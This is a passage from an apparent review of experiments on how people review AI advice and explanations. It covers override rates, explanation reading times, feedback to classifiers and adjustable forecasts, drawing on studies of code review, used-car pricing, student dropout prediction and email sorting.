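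| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Recommendations followed | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (66.7%) | 34 |
| Comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89.2%) | 11 |
| Comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77.5%) | 23 |

Participants trusted the AI most when they saw the detailed explanations, but they overrode it about twice as often as when they saw only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives developers more to object to, and that their disagreement may reflect better-calibrated trust.

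The results don't support the idea that trust was better calibrated. Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so by that standard all 68 overrides were mistakes. The standard isn't perfect, since a project may turn down sound code for reasons outsiders can't see. But with no wrong recommendations to catch, the experiment could not show any benefit from closer scrutiny.

One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the AI's recommendation to reject a change, so the participant accepted the change. If the argument did contradict the recommendation, the participant had noticed a fault in the explanation and responded by overriding a correct label. Non-experts in the bird experiment did much the same when the example pictures didn't match.

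The differences in overrides are also uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between comments and no explanation was significant. The difference between comments and detailed explanations just missed significance (p = .063) and amounts to about one extra override for every three participants. A programming error also caused some code changes to appear more often with one display than another, so the code itself may account for part of the difference.

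Participants probably didn't read everything. The comments and detailed explanations together would take about three minutes to read at ordinary speed, but the median decision with both took 130 seconds, including time spent looking at the code.

### Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a larger experiment that did include wrong advice. 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave every participant an overall verdict on each price, based on the car's photographs and specifications. These verdicts were right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, and some saw both.

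Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). Participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations therefore improved overall accuracy, but showed little sign of helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Sensitivity, calculated with the signal-detection formula applied earlier to the exam problems, was about 0.3 with and without explanations.

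Showing reviewers the separate verdicts also made them more likely to accept correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%; p = .040). The change came entirely from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed.

| Separate verdicts | Right advice followed, verdicts hidden | Right advice followed, verdicts shown | Wrong advice overridden, verdicts hidden | Wrong advice overridden, verdicts shown |
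|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants apparently took agreement between the separate verdicts as evidence that the overall verdict was right. But the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. The same language model also produced both, and it could make the same mistake about a car from its photographs and from its specifications.

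Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative. In a system where disagreement predicts errors, it would be sensible to find agreement reassuring and to treat disagreement as a warning, but these participants did not treat disagreement as a warning. The display didn't explain what disagreement meant, and each written reason for a separate verdict covered only the photographs or only the specifications. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining the conflict, but they have not tested this.

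### Why more overrides can mean worse decisions

In the used-car experiment, participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of decisions. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice on 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

However, participants had some ability to spot errors. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so random overrides would have introduced three mistakes for every one they corrected. Participants did better than that, but their overrides still introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

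People who saw neither explanations nor separate verdicts overrode the AI 35.1% of the time and made the right decision 61.8% of the time. People who saw both overrode it 25.9% of the time and were right 66.9% of the time. A manager who judged vigilance by the number of overrides would have preferred the less accurate group. Never overriding the AI would have given 75% accuracy here, but it isn't a sensible goal because a reviewer who accepts every label catches no errors.

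When there are only two possible answers, the effect of a change in overrides is simple to calculate:

An organisation can count overrides from its records, but to know how many were justified, it has to establish the correct label for at least a sample of cases. That sample should include cases where reviewers accepted the model's label, since overrides alone don't show how many errors reviewers missed.

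### Explanations that people barely read

Reviewers can act on a faulty explanation only if they read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analyses the behaviour of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a written explanation.

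In the second round of the experiment, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who took this test and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed the hidden-instruction test.

This doesn't mean that 87% ignored every explanation, because the researchers had put the instruction in the easiest case, where participants had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them. Across the experiment, participants took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Still, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

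Skipping an explanation can be a sensible use of time when the label already looks right. But reviewers who do this can fail to notice that a model is right for the wrong reasons, because its bad explanations accompany labels they have no reason to question.

The slowest answers were less accurate than the fastest. Final answers that took over 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for those that took under two seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases.

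When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The table breaks down these switches by whether participants reported previous experience with AI.

| Display and experience | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All displays, no AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| All displays, AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% |
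| Written explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Written explanation, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without AI experience found written explanations highly persuasive and followed them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with experience were more sceptical and seemed better at distinguishing good advice from bad. But their experience didn't help in the same way when bar charts conveyed the same kind of information. With the charts, they switched their answers 53.0% of the time when the AI was right and 59.0% when it was wrong.

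These patterns need confirmation. The researchers compared the groups' percentages without testing whether experience improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The written explanations and bar charts also came from the second round, which used a different model with the same accuracy. That model may have made its mistakes about different students, so differences between these displays and the others may not be due to the displays alone.

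### Giving people a way to correct the classifier

In all these experiments, participants could only choose an answer. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, also let some participants try to improve the classifier. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails into messages about hockey or baseball, and reviewed a classifier's labels for 20 emails. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some participants could give no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each label, and some named three words the classifier should treat as important.

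The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time. The first classifier was right on 15 of the 20 emails and the second on 18. The table shows how many people said they would feel frustrated using the less accurate classifier. Each figure comes from about 30 people.

| Feedback that participants could give | Without highlighted words | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
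| Correct the label | 27% | 62% |
| Name the important words | 23% | 48% |

Highlights made people more frustrated, less trusting of the classifier and less willing to use it, while feedback had the opposite effects. People who saw highlights but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. Those who saw highlights and could name better words were about as frustrated as people who had neither highlights nor feedback.

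Some of that frustration was justified, because the weaker classifier made mistakes and its highlights showed that it relied on poorly chosen words. The highlighting method also sometimes picked out words that counted against the label, so the highlights could look like bad reasons even when they accurately reflected the classifier's statistics.

With the stronger classifier, neither highlights nor feedback significantly affected frustration. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a 2021 survey, describes explanations without feedback as the most frustrating "in general situations", but the two experiments support that only for the weaker classifier. Among people who didn't see the stronger classifier's highlights, those who had to name important words as feedback trusted it less than those who didn't.

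Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the classifier after the experiment and measured its accuracy on other emails.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | After label corrections | After word suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Stronger | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The weaker classifier improved substantially, but the stronger one had little room to improve. Seeing the highlights changed the improvement by less than 0.2 percentage points. People could apparently suggest useful words without knowing which ones the classifier had used, perhaps because most already knew what distinguishes hockey from baseball. Reviewers might depend more on the highlights in a field they know less well.

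Participants never saw the improved classifiers, so better performance can't explain why those who gave feedback were less frustrated. Apparently, being able to respond and expecting the response to be used were enough to reduce frustration.

Correcting a model can also make people think less of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had 107 people check a simulated face detector that was right on 80% of pictures throughout. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the detector had got worse. According to the abstract, such feedback also lowered trust, but the trust questionnaire in this experiment showed no significant effect.

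Honeycutt and colleagues found no such effect on perceived accuracy or trust when people changed the highlighted words of a text classifier. They suggest that redrawing a box calls attention to an obvious mistake, whereas choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion. This explanation would fit the email experiment, where the most detailed feedback also involved words. However, the face and text tasks differed in many other ways.

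### Small adjustments to a flawed forecast

People may also accept an imperfect model more readily if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and offered a bonus for accuracy. They told participants that a statistical model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Most participants then had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

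In the first experiment, which had 288 participants, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by as much as they liked.

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. That rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a 2025 paper, suggests that adjusting a prediction gives people a sense of control and perhaps of ownership over the decision.

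People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, mainly because they used the model more. Their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. In a third experiment with 818 people, those assigned to use the model's forecasts unchanged were more accurate on the first set of forecasts than those who could adjust them freely.

Participants then chose a method for a second set of forecasts. Those who used the model and could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Because participants chose their own methods, differences between the groups may explain part of these gaps. But participants randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment.

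Being able to adjust forecasts also made people more satisfied, about equally so whether adjustment was limited or unlimited. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first set, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that the latter group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate those might be.

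Most of this doesn't apply directly to classifiers, because a reviewer can't adjust a diagnosis of melanoma by two percentiles. The closest equivalent is the rule that let people change 10 of 20 forecasts. A similar limit on overrides might make reviewers more willing to use a good classifier, but it would stop them from correcting all the errors of a bad one. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that large adjustments can improve forecasts when people have important information that the model lacks. A birdwatcher who knows where someone took a photograph may have such information.

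### Correcting a reason and reporting a fault

The forecasting experiments did not include explanations, so they can't show how people respond to bad ones. Other experiments have measured some possible responses more thoroughly than the rest.

| Response | What it can change | What experimenters have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the label | The decision on one case | How often people override right and wrong labels, and how accurate their final decisions are |
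| Correct the reason | The model's later answers, if developers use the correction | Frustration, trust and the model's accuracy after people suggest better words |
| Report a fault | The model or the explanation method, if someone investigates | Mostly indirect evidence, such as whether testers would recommend a faulty model for sale |

Correcting a classifier's reasons is especially useful when its label is right, because there is then no label error to correct. The 2018 paper *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* covers classifiers that label a picture correctly but rely on the wrong parts of it. The researchers tested whether corrected explanations could improve a classifier, but the corrections came from simulated users who, unlike real reviewers, never made mistakes or left anything out.

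Smith-Renner and colleagues studied real people, but asked them for feedback on every email. Participants rated the ability to give feedback as very important, averaging 6.4 out of 7 for the weaker classifier. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how often people would give feedback in practice. A moderator with hundreds of posts to check might well accept a correct label without mentioning its absurd highlights.

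Of the participants who could not give feedback on the weaker email classifier, 53% expected it to correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Some believed that such programs learn from their mistakes automatically. A reviewer who believes this might assume that overriding a label fixes the fault, and so see no need to report it.

Researchers could measure reporting directly by planting known faults in some explanations and giving reviewers a separate way to flag them. They would need to count both the faults reported and the sound explanations flagged by mistake, since every false report takes time to investigate. If reviewers flagged bad explanations while still accepting the correct labels beside them, their reports would help developers without making the decisions worse.
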